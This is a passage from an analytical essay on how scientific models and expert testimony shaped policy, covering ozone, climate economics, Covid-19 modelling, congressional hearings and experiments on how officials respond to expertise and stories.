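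The models then gave less support to people who wanted further limits on CFCs. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that steady CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The theory had not changed, but chemists kept remeasuring how fast the reactions run, and one new measurement could halve or double the result. Manufacturers argued, reasonably, for waiting until the estimate settled. In 1980 the EPA had proposed limits on total production, but it let the proposal lapse under Reagan.

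### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen about 40 per cent between the mid-1970s and 1984. No model had predicted this. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but the software had flagged them as probable errors.

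The models had not predicted the hole because they included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. Harmless chlorine compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and turn into forms that sunlight can break up in spring. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this in 1986. Scientists tested it with aircraft flights into the hole in August and September 1987, and announced strong evidence implicating CFCs on 30 September.

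By then governments had already acted. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later insisted that the ozone hole had little influence on the agreement, because nobody could yet explain the hole and the negotiators left it aside. He gave more credit to the models. At a meeting in Würzburg in April 1987, scientists from several countries had found that their models gave broadly similar results when run with the same emissions, and that freezing CFC production would not be enough.

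The Americans also had an unusually favourable cost-benefit analysis. The EPA estimated in 1987 that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion through 2075 and bring it about $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would exceed the cost even if they were cut by 99 per cent. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the agency still expected benefits of $1,373 billion for the same cost. The president's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion that spring, while the administration was still arguing over its position. This helped the treaty's supporters against officials who disliked it, including an interior secretary who, newspapers reported, preferred that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses.

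No cheap CFC substitute for use in refrigerators existed in 1987, although cheap substitutes are a popular explanation for the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, had wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. In 1986 it supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The company therefore expected to find a solution at a tolerable price, but did not yet have one.

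The dates are more reliable evidence than memoirs of what moved governments. In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper reported the ozone hole, governments had only the models to go on, and they signed the Vienna Convention, which contained no limits. Two and a half years later they agreed to a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and in 1990, with the cause of the hole established, they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. The hole is the most plausible reason for the faster pace, whatever the delegates said during the negotiations. The models mattered more for the terms, since only they could show how the effects of a freeze would differ from those of a halving. The low cost of cutting CFCs made it possible for the United States to want the treaty. Without the models, nobody would have known to suspect CFCs when the hole appeared.

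### Hansen's testimony

James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate laboratory in New York, testified to a Senate committee on 23 June 1988, during a drought and on a day of record heat in Washington. He said he was 99 per cent confident that the recent warming was not due to chance. The figure came from a simple calculation. Global temperature was about 0.4°C above its 1951–1980 average, or about three times the standard deviation of its natural year-to-year variation (about 0.13°C). A departure that large should happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

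Hansen also presented a climate model with three scenarios for future emissions. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked it thirty years later and found that the scenario Hansen thought most plausible had overestimated the warming by about half. Most of the error came from the emissions he assumed, especially of methane and CFCs, rather than from how the model calculated the warming they would cause. He could not have known how well the Montreal Protocol would reduce CFC emissions.

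The testimony reached the front pages, and by the end of the year the United Nations had set up its climate panel. But the newspapers mostly reported the 99 per cent figure and the heat, and few senators are likely to have compared the scenarios.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a sum of money

Hansen's model predicted temperatures. A legislator who wants to know how much it is worth paying to avoid them needs an economic model as well. The best known is DICE, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began building around 1990 and which won him a Nobel prize in 2018. Models of this kind work in four steps:

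1. A forecast of population, output and technology gives the emissions for each year.
2. A simplified climate model turns the emissions into a rise in temperature.
3. A damage function turns the temperature into lost income.
4. A discount rate turns losses in future years into today's money.

In the 2016 version of DICE, the damage function sets the share of world output lost at 0.00236 × T², where T is the warming in degrees Celsius since pre-industrial times. This gives a loss of 2.1 per cent at 3°C and 8.5 per cent at 6°C.

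To find the social cost of carbon, the economist runs the model once as it is and once with an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. If the extra tonne adds damage ΔDₜ in year t, and the discount rate is r, then:

social cost of carbon = the sum over all years of ΔDₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

A rule that costs $40 per tonne of emissions avoided is worth having if the social cost of a tonne is $50, but not if it is $30.

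Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the discount rate, r, affects climate policy even more than it affects ordinary regulations. Suppose emissions today will cause $1,000 billion of damage in 100 years. At 2 per cent, that damage is worth 1,000/1.02¹⁰⁰, or about $138 billion today. At 3 per cent it is worth $52 billion, and at 7 per cent only about $1.2 billion. Someone using 2 per cent would spend about 120 times as much to prevent the same damage as someone using 7 per cent.

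Economists often build up the rate from a formula:

r = δ + η × g

In this formula, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η measures how much less an extra dollar matters to someone who is richer, and δ is the discount applied to people's welfare merely because they live later. Nicholas Stern, in his 2006 review for the British government, took δ as 0.1 per cent, η as 1 and g as 1.3 per cent, which gives 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus, who wanted to match the returns people get on investments, used values close to 1.5 per cent, 2 and 2 per cent, which give 5.5 per cent. The $1,000 billion is worth about $249 billion today on Stern's figures and less than $5 billion on Nordhaus's. More climate data would not settle that disagreement, because much of it is about what the living owe to people not yet born.

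### The official figure, 2008–2026

American agencies at first gave carbon emissions no value. A federal appeals court ended that in 2007, holding in a case about fuel economy rules that whatever the right value was, it was "certainly not zero". Barack Obama's administration set up a working group, which averaged results from DICE and two other models and published its first estimates in 2010. The table shows the main official value of a tonne emitted in 2020.

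| Published | Dollars per tonne | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | 26 (2007 prices) | Worldwide | 3% |
| Obama, 2016 | 42 (2007 prices) | Worldwide | 3% |
| Trump, from 2017 | 1 to 7 (2018 prices) | United States only | 7% and 3% |
| Biden, 2021 | 51 (2020 prices) | Worldwide | 3% |
| Biden's EPA, 2023 | 190 (2020 prices) | Worldwide | 2% |

The $42 and $51 figures are the same estimate before and after adjusting for inflation. The fall to $7 came almost entirely from leaving out damage to other countries, and the further fall to $1 from discounting at 7 per cent. The EPA's later figure used newer research on damage as well as a lower discount rate. With that research, the agency estimated $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent.

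On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026, the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. The official value of a tonne of emissions rose from $1 to $190 and was then dropped, all within about six years, and no discovery about the climate explains changes that large.

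### Pindyck's criticism

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in a 2013 article what these models tell us about climate policy and answered "very little". He supports a carbon tax despite his criticism of the models. He objects that a modeller can get almost any result by choosing the discount rate. He considers the damage function worse because he thinks neither theory nor data support it. Nobody has observed an economy at 5°C of warming, so a formula that fits small changes is a guess about large ones. The models also leave out most of what a catastrophe would involve, even though the chance of catastrophe may be the best reason to act. Pindyck thinks the apparent precision of the results misleads people about how much economists know.

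Modellers have a good answer to part of this criticism. A government that refuses to put a dollar value on the damage from carbon emissions still decides how strict its rules should be, and each decision implies a value that nobody has to defend. With a model, an opponent can see the discount rate and change it, as the first Trump administration did. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, who had both worked on climate policy in government, made a similar argument in 2017 and proposed regular updates by outside scientists. The damage estimates have also become less arbitrary, though they still provide little information about catastrophe. By 2023 the EPA was relying on studies of how heat affects deaths, harvests and energy use, which mostly raised the figure.

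Pindyck offered his own replacement in a paper published in 2019. He asked several hundred experts how likely climate change was to cause extreme economic losses and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. From their answers he calculated a social cost of $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 if he dropped the outliers and kept only the confident respondents. This method's reliance on judgement is more explicit than a damage function's, but the problem remains because the experts haven't seen 5°C of warming either.

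### Better models, few laws

Climate legislation in the United States did not follow the growth of climate economics, which counts against the view that models move legislatures. In 1992 the Senate approved a climate treaty that set no binding limits on emissions. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference on binding limits, it voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, passed the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie. It relied mainly on subsidies, although economists who calculate the social cost of carbon generally prefer a tax. In 2025 Congress ended many of the subsidies early.

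The cost-benefit requirement applies to agency rules, and agencies used the social cost of carbon in dozens of them. But a president can change a rule, or the estimate it relies on, far more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

Britain is a partial exception. The Stern Review estimated that unchecked warming could cost the equivalent of 5 to 20 per cent of consumption, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1 per cent of output. Two years later Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which set binding targets, with almost no opposition. All the main parties already wanted to look green by then, so politicians may have been reassured by Stern's numbers more than persuaded by them.

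In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered an explanation that gives the models more credit. He compared the EPA's figures for the Montreal Protocol with an estimate by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it benefits of about $12 billion. On this view, the Americans followed the cost-benefit analysis both times. The Senate voted before that estimate was made, so it can't have relied on it, but senators did not need a model to see that Kyoto would be expensive and that much of the gain would go to foreigners. The official figure fell from about $50 to $7 when the government stopped counting damage abroad, which also shows that a policy may benefit the world in a model and still leave the people voting on it worse off.

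### What Report 9 assumed

In 2020 epidemiologists had a few weeks to warn governments that had ignored climate modellers for decades. On 16 March Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), a team at Imperial College London, published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. They had adapted a simulation, built for influenza, that places individual people in households, schools and workplaces matching census data and simulates the spread of infection between them.

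Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each person infected with Covid-19 would at first infect 2.4 others, and that 0.9 per cent of those infected would die, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. They predicted that if nobody did anything, 81 per cent of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They called this case unlikely, since people would change their behaviour without orders.

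The report compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic by isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. This would halve deaths in Great Britain to about 250,000, but patients would still need eight times as many intensive care beds as the country had. Suppression would add distancing for everyone and probably the closure of schools, so that each case led to fewer than one new case. With all these measures, the model projected between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years, depending on how early the government acted. The restrictions would have to be in force for roughly three-quarters of that time, or until a vaccine arrived.

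Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They also wrote that they had not considered its economic or ethical implications, so the conclusion went further than the analysis. The simulation could show that mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals, but not that preventing this was worth closing the schools, though most people would probably have agreed that it was.

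The headline figure did not need a simulation. Suppose people mix at random, let R₀ be the number of people each case infects at the start, and let z be the share of the population who eventually catch the virus. A person escapes infection with probability e^(−R₀z), so:

1 − z = e^(−R₀z)

For R₀ = 2.4 this gives z = 0.88. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and 65 million × 0.88 × 0.009 is about 515,000 deaths. The close match is partly luck, since the simulation had fewer people infected. But anyone with the two main assumptions could have worked out the right order of magnitude by hand.

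### Did the model change the policy?

On the day Report 9 came out, the British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and the White House asked Americans to avoid groups of more than ten. Britain imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The World Economic Forum (2020), which reprinted the report's charts that month, noted that the report had not yet been peer reviewed. No climate model has been followed by so much government action so quickly, and many people concluded that Report 9 had changed the policy by itself.

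The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a new strategy already taking shape in Downing Street on Saturday 14 March, two days before publication. Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, later testified that models had not played a big part in the move to lockdown. Michael Simmons's Spectator report on this testimony also quotes written evidence from Ben Warner, Cummings's data adviser, on the choice between mitigation and suppression: "Simple calculations allow for reasonable approximations of the outcome."

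This doesn't quite rule out the model's influence. Ferguson's team had been sharing results with official advisers for weeks before publication, so the publication date is weak evidence of when their work had its effect. Warner's evidence counts against the need for an elaborate simulation, but not against the need for formal analysis, which includes simple calculations with stated assumptions.

The main change in mid-March was in the data. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had ruled out mitigation only "in the last few days", after experience in Italy and Britain doubled the estimated need for intensive care. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had thought.

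Alarming estimates were available by February 2020. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson said that his group published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February, and that the government's modelling committee did not include such estimates in its consensus statement until March. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reported that Graham Medley, who co-chaired that committee, said it was clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, called February "a lost month" and found that all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80 per cent of people would catch the virus.

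So for several weeks ministers had a number close to the one that supposedly changed their minds in March. It seemed a distant worst case until hospitals in Lombardy filled up. Television pictures from Italy may well have lent weight to Report 9, as the ozone hole did to the ozone models, though nobody can separate their effect from that of the new data.

### The inquiry and the 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on these decisions on 20 November 2025. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) sums up the response as "too little, too late". Hallett rejected the claim that the lockdown was a mistake, but she found that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary. She praised the government's scientific advisers and criticised ministers for never giving them clear objectives, and for repeating that they were "following the science",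 as though the scientists had made the decisions. She also found that none of the governments had adequately considered how a lockdown would affect the economy, schoolchildren and vulnerable people. Ministers therefore had a detailed model of the lockdown's benefits but no comparable analysis of its costs.

Cummings called the report a rewriting of history. In a statement covered by the BBC, he said the experts had at first "advised against any serious restrictions". He has a point about the timing, since Report 9 itself dates the case against mitigation to mid-March. But the inquiry also criticised ministers over February, when they could have expanded testing and planned for restrictions without waiting for a lockdown recommendation.

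The inquiry's most quoted finding, that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, also came from a model. Ferguson's evidence and a related paper estimated a 48 per cent reduction in deaths, which the inquiry converted into a number of deaths. These figures imply that about 48,000 people died in England in the first wave. That is more than Report 9 had projected for all of Great Britain over two years under full suppression, even with the latest start it tested.

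Ed Humpherson, head of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, then objected to the statement in the inquiry's summary that modelling had "established" the reduction. His letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, is dated 19 February 2026 on the inquiry's website. He had also learned from Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week. The summary mentioned only the lockdown, and moving that alone would presumably have saved fewer lives.

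In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted the first point, that "established" was too definitive, and noted that the full report said "estimated" and "could have". On the second, he said that the paper had not made its assumption clear, and he stood by the finding on timing, which rested on all the evidence and not on one model. That is fair, but the summary still dropped the caveats on a model's result, much as the public assessment of Iraq's weapons dropped the caveats in the secret one. This time an official body had the standing to check, and the inquiry published the correction.

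### Climate policy as a guide to AI

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Jonathan Wiener and Arden Rowell look to climate change policy for lessons for AI. Wiener worked on the 1992 climate treaty for the American government and has long argued that societies mishandle rare catastrophes in a predictable way.

Wiener set out that argument in a 2016 article, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. People usually worry more than experts do about dangers they have seen, such as plane crashes. He thinks experts worry more about catastrophes that have never happened, because the public has no memory of them. People also become numb as the number of possible victims grows. Threats of punishment fail too, since a large enough disaster may leave no court to hold anyone liable. Wiener concludes that the best reason to act early against such catastrophes is that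 nobody can learn from experience with them. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, because most policies are uncertain and governments can usually try something and correct it.

Ozone and Covid-19 fit this account rather well. In both cases, governments had models first and acted when there was visible evidence, while recovery was still possible. Climate change is a less exact precedent for AI than it looks, because warming is gradual. Hansen's predictions could be checked against thirty years of temperature records, and each summer brings more evidence. A sudden loss of control over AI would give modellers no such record, although smaller incidents might serve the purpose if they came first and people took them as warnings.

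Wiener also insists that precautions carry risks, so governments should analyse the remedy as carefully as the danger. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

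## Expert testimony in legislatures: who is heard and what it changes

James Hansen could warn a Senate committee about global warming in 1988 because it had invited him to testify. Witnesses testify before the US Congress only by invitation or subpoena, so members have considerable control over which warnings they hear and from whom.

### How committees choose witnesses

The chair of a committee, who belongs to the majority party, decides whom to invite after hearing suggestions from colleagues and staff. In the House, minority party members can also call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), they rarely invoke this right, because the majority usually agrees to invite someone they want. The chair sets the day for these witnesses, and the committee can refuse testimony it considers off the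 subject, so minority members who think the hearing should address a different question may not be able to call witnesses on it.

Officially, committees hold hearings to gather information and opinions on legislation, oversee agencies, investigate events and, in the Senate, examine the president's nominees. House members get five minutes each to question a witness. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* describes the questioning as a chance to build a public record and gather information for later action. Many members use their minutes to make speeches. But staff study the testimony when they prepare questions, and journalists and other officials can read the transcript later, so a hearing can inform people even if the members in the room learn little.

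A chair who has already decided what to do can also use a hearing to build support for it. Outsiders can see the witness list but not the chair's motives.

### Who testifies

Ban, Park and You (2023) compiled the largest collection of witness lists for *How Are Politicians Informed*, covering 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up 25 per cent of the witnesses, companies, trade associations and farm groups 17 per cent, think tanks and universities about 8 per cent, and private citizens less than 3 per cent. Committees now hear about a fifth as many witnesses as they did at the peak in the late 1970s.

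Ban and colleagues also counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers used these words most, and citizens and religious groups used them least. In testimony of average length (about 1,900 words), an official would use 32 more of them than a citizen. The count measures how analytical a witness sounds, so a mistaken estimate stated confidently would score as high as a sound one.

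Committees invite larger shares of federal officials, researchers and companies to hearings without a bill, and larger shares of unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings on one. Ban and colleagues conclude that chairs want to learn about a subject before they take a position, and afterwards want to build a case for the bill and find out who will support it. That is plausible, but unions and trade groups may simply push harder to testify when a bill gives them something definite to fight over. Either way, researchers have their best chance of being heard before the committee has a bill.

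When the party opposing the president controls the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rises by about 2 points, from an average of 9.3 per cent. The share of officials falls mainly on subjects the president has made a priority. Committees apparently choose experts partly based on who employs them.

### Why new subjects bring in academics

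In the working paper *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye identified 22,747 appearances by researchers from major research universities at hearings between 1969 and 2021. These academics testified at only 21 per cent of hearings, and made up 18 per cent of the witnesses at those hearings.

Dye measured how new a hearing's subject was by comparing the hearing's summary with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. One measure counted words that had never appeared before, such as "blockchain" when cryptocurrency first came up. Since a new word can describe an old subject, as "climate change" did when it replaced "global warming", Dye also used a language model to measure differences in meaning. On every measure, academics made up a larger share of the witnesses when the subject was newer. For the House Science Committee, their predicted share was about six percentage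 points higher for a fairly unfamiliar subject than for a fairly familiar one. Think tanks and federal agencies had smaller shares at hearings on newer subjects, as did Congress's own analysts on most measures.

Dye attributes this to what each employer rewards. Universities promote people for original work that other researchers respect, so an academic can spend ten years on a problem no politician has heard of. A think tank has to show its donors that it has influence, and an agency has to protect its budget, so both tend to wait until a subject is popular before working on it. When a new problem reaches Congress, academics may be almost the only people who know much about it. Think tanks and agencies catch up later and write briefings that are easier to read.

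The pattern is better supported than the explanation, because Dye could not observe what each organisation knew at the time. Federal officials may miss the early hearings because no agency runs a programme on the subject yet. But the timing is a problem for anyone who wants formal analysis of a new danger, because the agencies and congressional analysts most likely to estimate what a law would cost are less prominent when academics are first describing the problem.

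### Which science each party cites

Committees also rely on research whose authors never testify. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang matched committee reports since 1995, hearings since 2001 and 191,118 think tank documents to a database of scientific papers. Northwestern University's *Science is used differently by policymakers in different parties* reports that documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees, and that left-leaning think tanks were five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones.

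The two sides also cited different papers on the same subject. An earlier draft, *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), gives an example: in think tank documents about weather, those from the left tended to cite research on the economic costs of climate change, while those from the right cited research on past ice ages and on how carbon dioxide affects plants.

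These figures group citations by the party that controlled the committee, so a study that a Republican's witness mentions at a hearing with a Democratic chair counts as a Democratic citation. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it made an average of 188 more citations to science in the next Congress, so control itself probably makes a difference. Part of the reason may be that Democrats trust scientists more. In a survey of some 3,500 officials and other political professionals, 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased knowledge.

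Only 5 to 6 per cent of the papers were cited by both parties. This figure overstates the partisan divide, because a paper cited by only one document can't be shared. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) therefore looked only at papers with at least two citations. They also shuffled the party labels at random to calculate how much overlap there would be if party made no difference.

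| Source of the citations | Papers cited by both sides | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and think tanks combined | 6.70% | 14.08% |
| Congress alone | 14.88% | 20.82% |
| Think tanks alone | 7.43% | 15.60% |

Congressional committees shared about 70 per cent as many papers as expected by chance, while think tanks shared less than half as many as expected. The combined figure of 6.7 per cent, which people are likely to quote, makes Congress look more divided over science than it is.

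Shared papers were common in taxation and healthcare costs but rare in environmental governance, race and gender. In computer science, the overlap was only 20 to 25 per cent of what would be expected by chance. The shared papers also tended to be older and have far more citations from other scientists, so recent research on a new technology starts at a disadvantage.

A citation doesn't show whether a paper changed anyone's mind, since staff can look for one after the chair has settled on a position. Better knowledge doesn't remove partisan division either. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, found that government officials know the facts better than the public does but are just as divided by party in their beliefs about them.

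### What legislators say moves them

In 2012 interviewers telephoned state legislators across the United States and asked how testimony influenced their decisions. *Hearing from all sides* (Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues, 2015) classified the answers of the 862 who took part. About 81 per cent indicated that testimony influenced them at least somewhat or under certain conditions, and 2 per cent indicated that it did not. The other answers were unclear. Testimony most often made legislators more aware of an issue. Some then did their own research or amended a bill, but only 6 per cent said that testimony changed their vote.

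When asked what made testimony influential, legislators most often mentioned the witness, especially the person's credibility and knowledge of the subject. Nearly half mentioned the content, such as data or unbiased information, and fewer mentioned personal stories.

The answers are weak evidence of what influences legislators. The interviewers asked "How does this influence your decisions about policy?", which assumes that it does. Few politicians like to admit that they had already made up their minds or that a sad story swayed them, so the survey probably exaggerates the influence of data and understates that of stories. The 6 per cent could be too low, because the interviewers did not ask directly about votes and a legislator whose vote was affected might not have mentioned it. Moreland-Russell and colleagues could not compare the answers with what legislators did. One legislator said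 "It doesn't take long to sort out the liars", but the survey cannot show whether legislators can reliably do so.

### Lee's experiment

An experiment avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on officials knowing what influences them. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts* (Lee, 2021) surveyed 690 state and local policymakers, including some legislative staff, about needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified (GMO) foods, and rent control. All of them read a short description of the policy, and a randomly chosen group also read one sentence saying that experts from several universities had studied the question and reached a conclusion. Lee then asked everyone what share of experts held that view and whether they themselves supported the policy.

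| Policy | Experts' conclusion in the message | Shift in estimated expert agreement | Shift in policy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | They do not increase drug use | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| GMO ban | The foods are safe to eat | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Rent control | It does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The shifts are towards the experts' views and are measured on scales from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.09 is about half a step on a seven-step scale from strong support to strong opposition. The change in views on needle exchanges was small enough to be due to chance, though officials who answered both before and after reading the message did move slightly.

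On average, Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts, even when the conclusion was unwelcome to their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced the published results almost exactly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts*. But the parties differed more when Lee, in the appendix, counted only whether officials ended up on the experts' side. By that measure, the message raised opposition to rent control by about 21 percentage points among Republicans, from 49 per cent, and by only 5 points among Democrats, from 13 per cent. Lee accepts that partisan motives may have influenced officials alongside a desire to be accurate.

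The message gave no reasons, so the officials who changed their views were deferring to the experts' standing. They would presumably have changed them just as much if the experts had been wrong. They also heard no opposing view, and they gave their opinions within minutes, without having to defend them to voters. A committee hearing is a harder test of experts' influence because it usually includes a witness who disagrees.

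### Experts who disagree or have something to sell

Committee members cannot tell from a panel of witnesses how divided specialists are. A committee that wants to look fair may invite one witness from each camp, and members will then see an even split even if 95 out of 100 economists agree. If the chair invites only economists who share the chair's view, members will see agreement even if the profession is divided.

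Even an accurate count of who holds each view can mislead. The Energy Department was outnumbered but right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, and a senator needed to hear its reasons. In advice on running hearings, the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) suggest reading one witness a claim from another's written testimony and asking for a response. This can show whether the witnesses disagree about facts or values, though five minutes of questioning is little time to find out. Measurement can settle a dispute between physicists about a cross-section, but the economists Nordhaus and Stern disagreed partly about what people owe to future generations, and economists have no special authority on that question.

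The Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, studied new technologies for congressional committees and helped them sort through competing expert opinions. House Republicans eliminated its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had used it most with the others, and found that the share of researchers among their witnesses fell by at least 24 per cent. They suggest that these committees didn't replace the office with more outside researchers because they had lost the people who knew whom to ask. The comparison rests on only two such committees, so something else may have contributed, but general cuts in committee staff probably don't explain the fall because they affected the other committees too.

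Witnesses with a commercial interest pose a problem because they are often the ones who know the most, as chemical companies knew more than anyone about replacing CFCs. A legislator should ask how likely the witness would be to give the same testimony if it were false. Suppose a company's scientist would call a product safe 95 per cent of the time if it is safe and 90 per cent of the time if it is not. A legislator who was 50 per cent confident that the product is safe should become only slightly more confident after hearing this testimony, moving to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 per cent. If an independent scientist would call it safe 90 per cent of the time when it is and 20 per cent when it is not, the same testimony should raise the legislator's confidence from 50 per cent to 90/(90 + 20), or about 82 per cent.

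A company's scientist can testify in its favor without lying, because the company can choose someone who believes in the product. The scientist's measurements may still be valuable, because other people can check them. Testimony against a witness's own interest deserves extra weight, but it can be hard to tell whether testimony does go against that interest, as when the heads of AI companies warn about AI.

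Disclosure rules help only if they cover the interests that could bias a witness's testimony. The House has a "truth in testimony" rule, which the Congressional Research Service (2010) describes as a way to help members evaluate a witness's views. In 2011 the rule required witnesses from outside government to submit a curriculum vitae and list their recent federal grants, but it did not require a consultant to disclose fees from a company that stood to gain from the bill.

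### Counting signatures

When experts disagree, advocates often produce an open letter with a long list of signatures. Each name adds less than it seems to if the signatories rely on the same evidence. Suppose n equally good experts estimate a risk, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

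effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors, ρ, is 0.2, then 100 experts are as informative as 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 are as informative as 5.0. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5, however many experts sign. Five equally good experts who reached the same answer by unrelated methods would be about as informative as the thousand. The value of 0.2 is made up for illustration, and the real correlation is usually unknown, but experts who trained together and read the same papers surely share some of their mistakes.

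A letter also omits the people who did not sign. If 500 people in a field of 20,000 sign, the other 97.5 per cent may disagree, or they may never have seen the letter. Credentials can also mislead when they come from another field. The Nobel prizes of Krugman and Stiglitz are a good reason to ask them how AI might affect wages, but a weaker reason to trust them on how fast AI will improve.

A legislator can ask someone else to check an expert's reasons, as James Chadwick checked the Frisch–Peierls cross-section, but a list of signatures gives no reasons to check. Signatures are more useful earlier, when a committee chair wants to know whether an unfamiliar worry is one person's obsession or common enough among specialists to deserve a hearing.

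## Experiments on how officials respond to stories, studies and numbers, 2012–2026

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment on how officials respond to arguments that comes closest to the dispute over AI. To test what gets a legislative office's attention, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy, varying the contents at random.

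### Stories in the inbox

All six versions of the email invited the office to a webinar on AI for state legislators. Two versions told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two were controls with only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and international competition and the other stressed ethics. Schiff and Schiff mention two of the stories, one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

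Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. They did not measure what legislators thought about AI afterwards or how they voted, so the results are evidence only about getting an office's attention.

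The percentages are relative increases, so the gap between them looks bigger than it is. If 10 per cent of the control offices engaged, 12.8 per cent would engage with expert information and 13.4 per cent with a story, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. With about 2,400 offices receiving each kind of email, chance would often produce a gap that size, so Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, not better. This was still surprising, because many people assume that legislators facing a technical subject mostly want technical help.

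The control email was also rather dull, so some of the increase may have come from giving people something more interesting to click on than a think tank's website. This would apply to the fact sheets as much as to the stories.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition, regardless of party. But both stories concerned something that had already happened or was under way, and someone who warns of human extinction has no case like Robert Williams's to describe.

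### When a story backfires

It is easier to get legislators to click on a message than to change their minds, particularly when they already know the subject. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, surveyed 623 state legislators in late 2019 about public support for childcare. Some first read a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, a working couple in Denver struggling to find affordable care for their two young children. Others read the same case for the policies without characters, or a combination of the two, and a control group read nothing.

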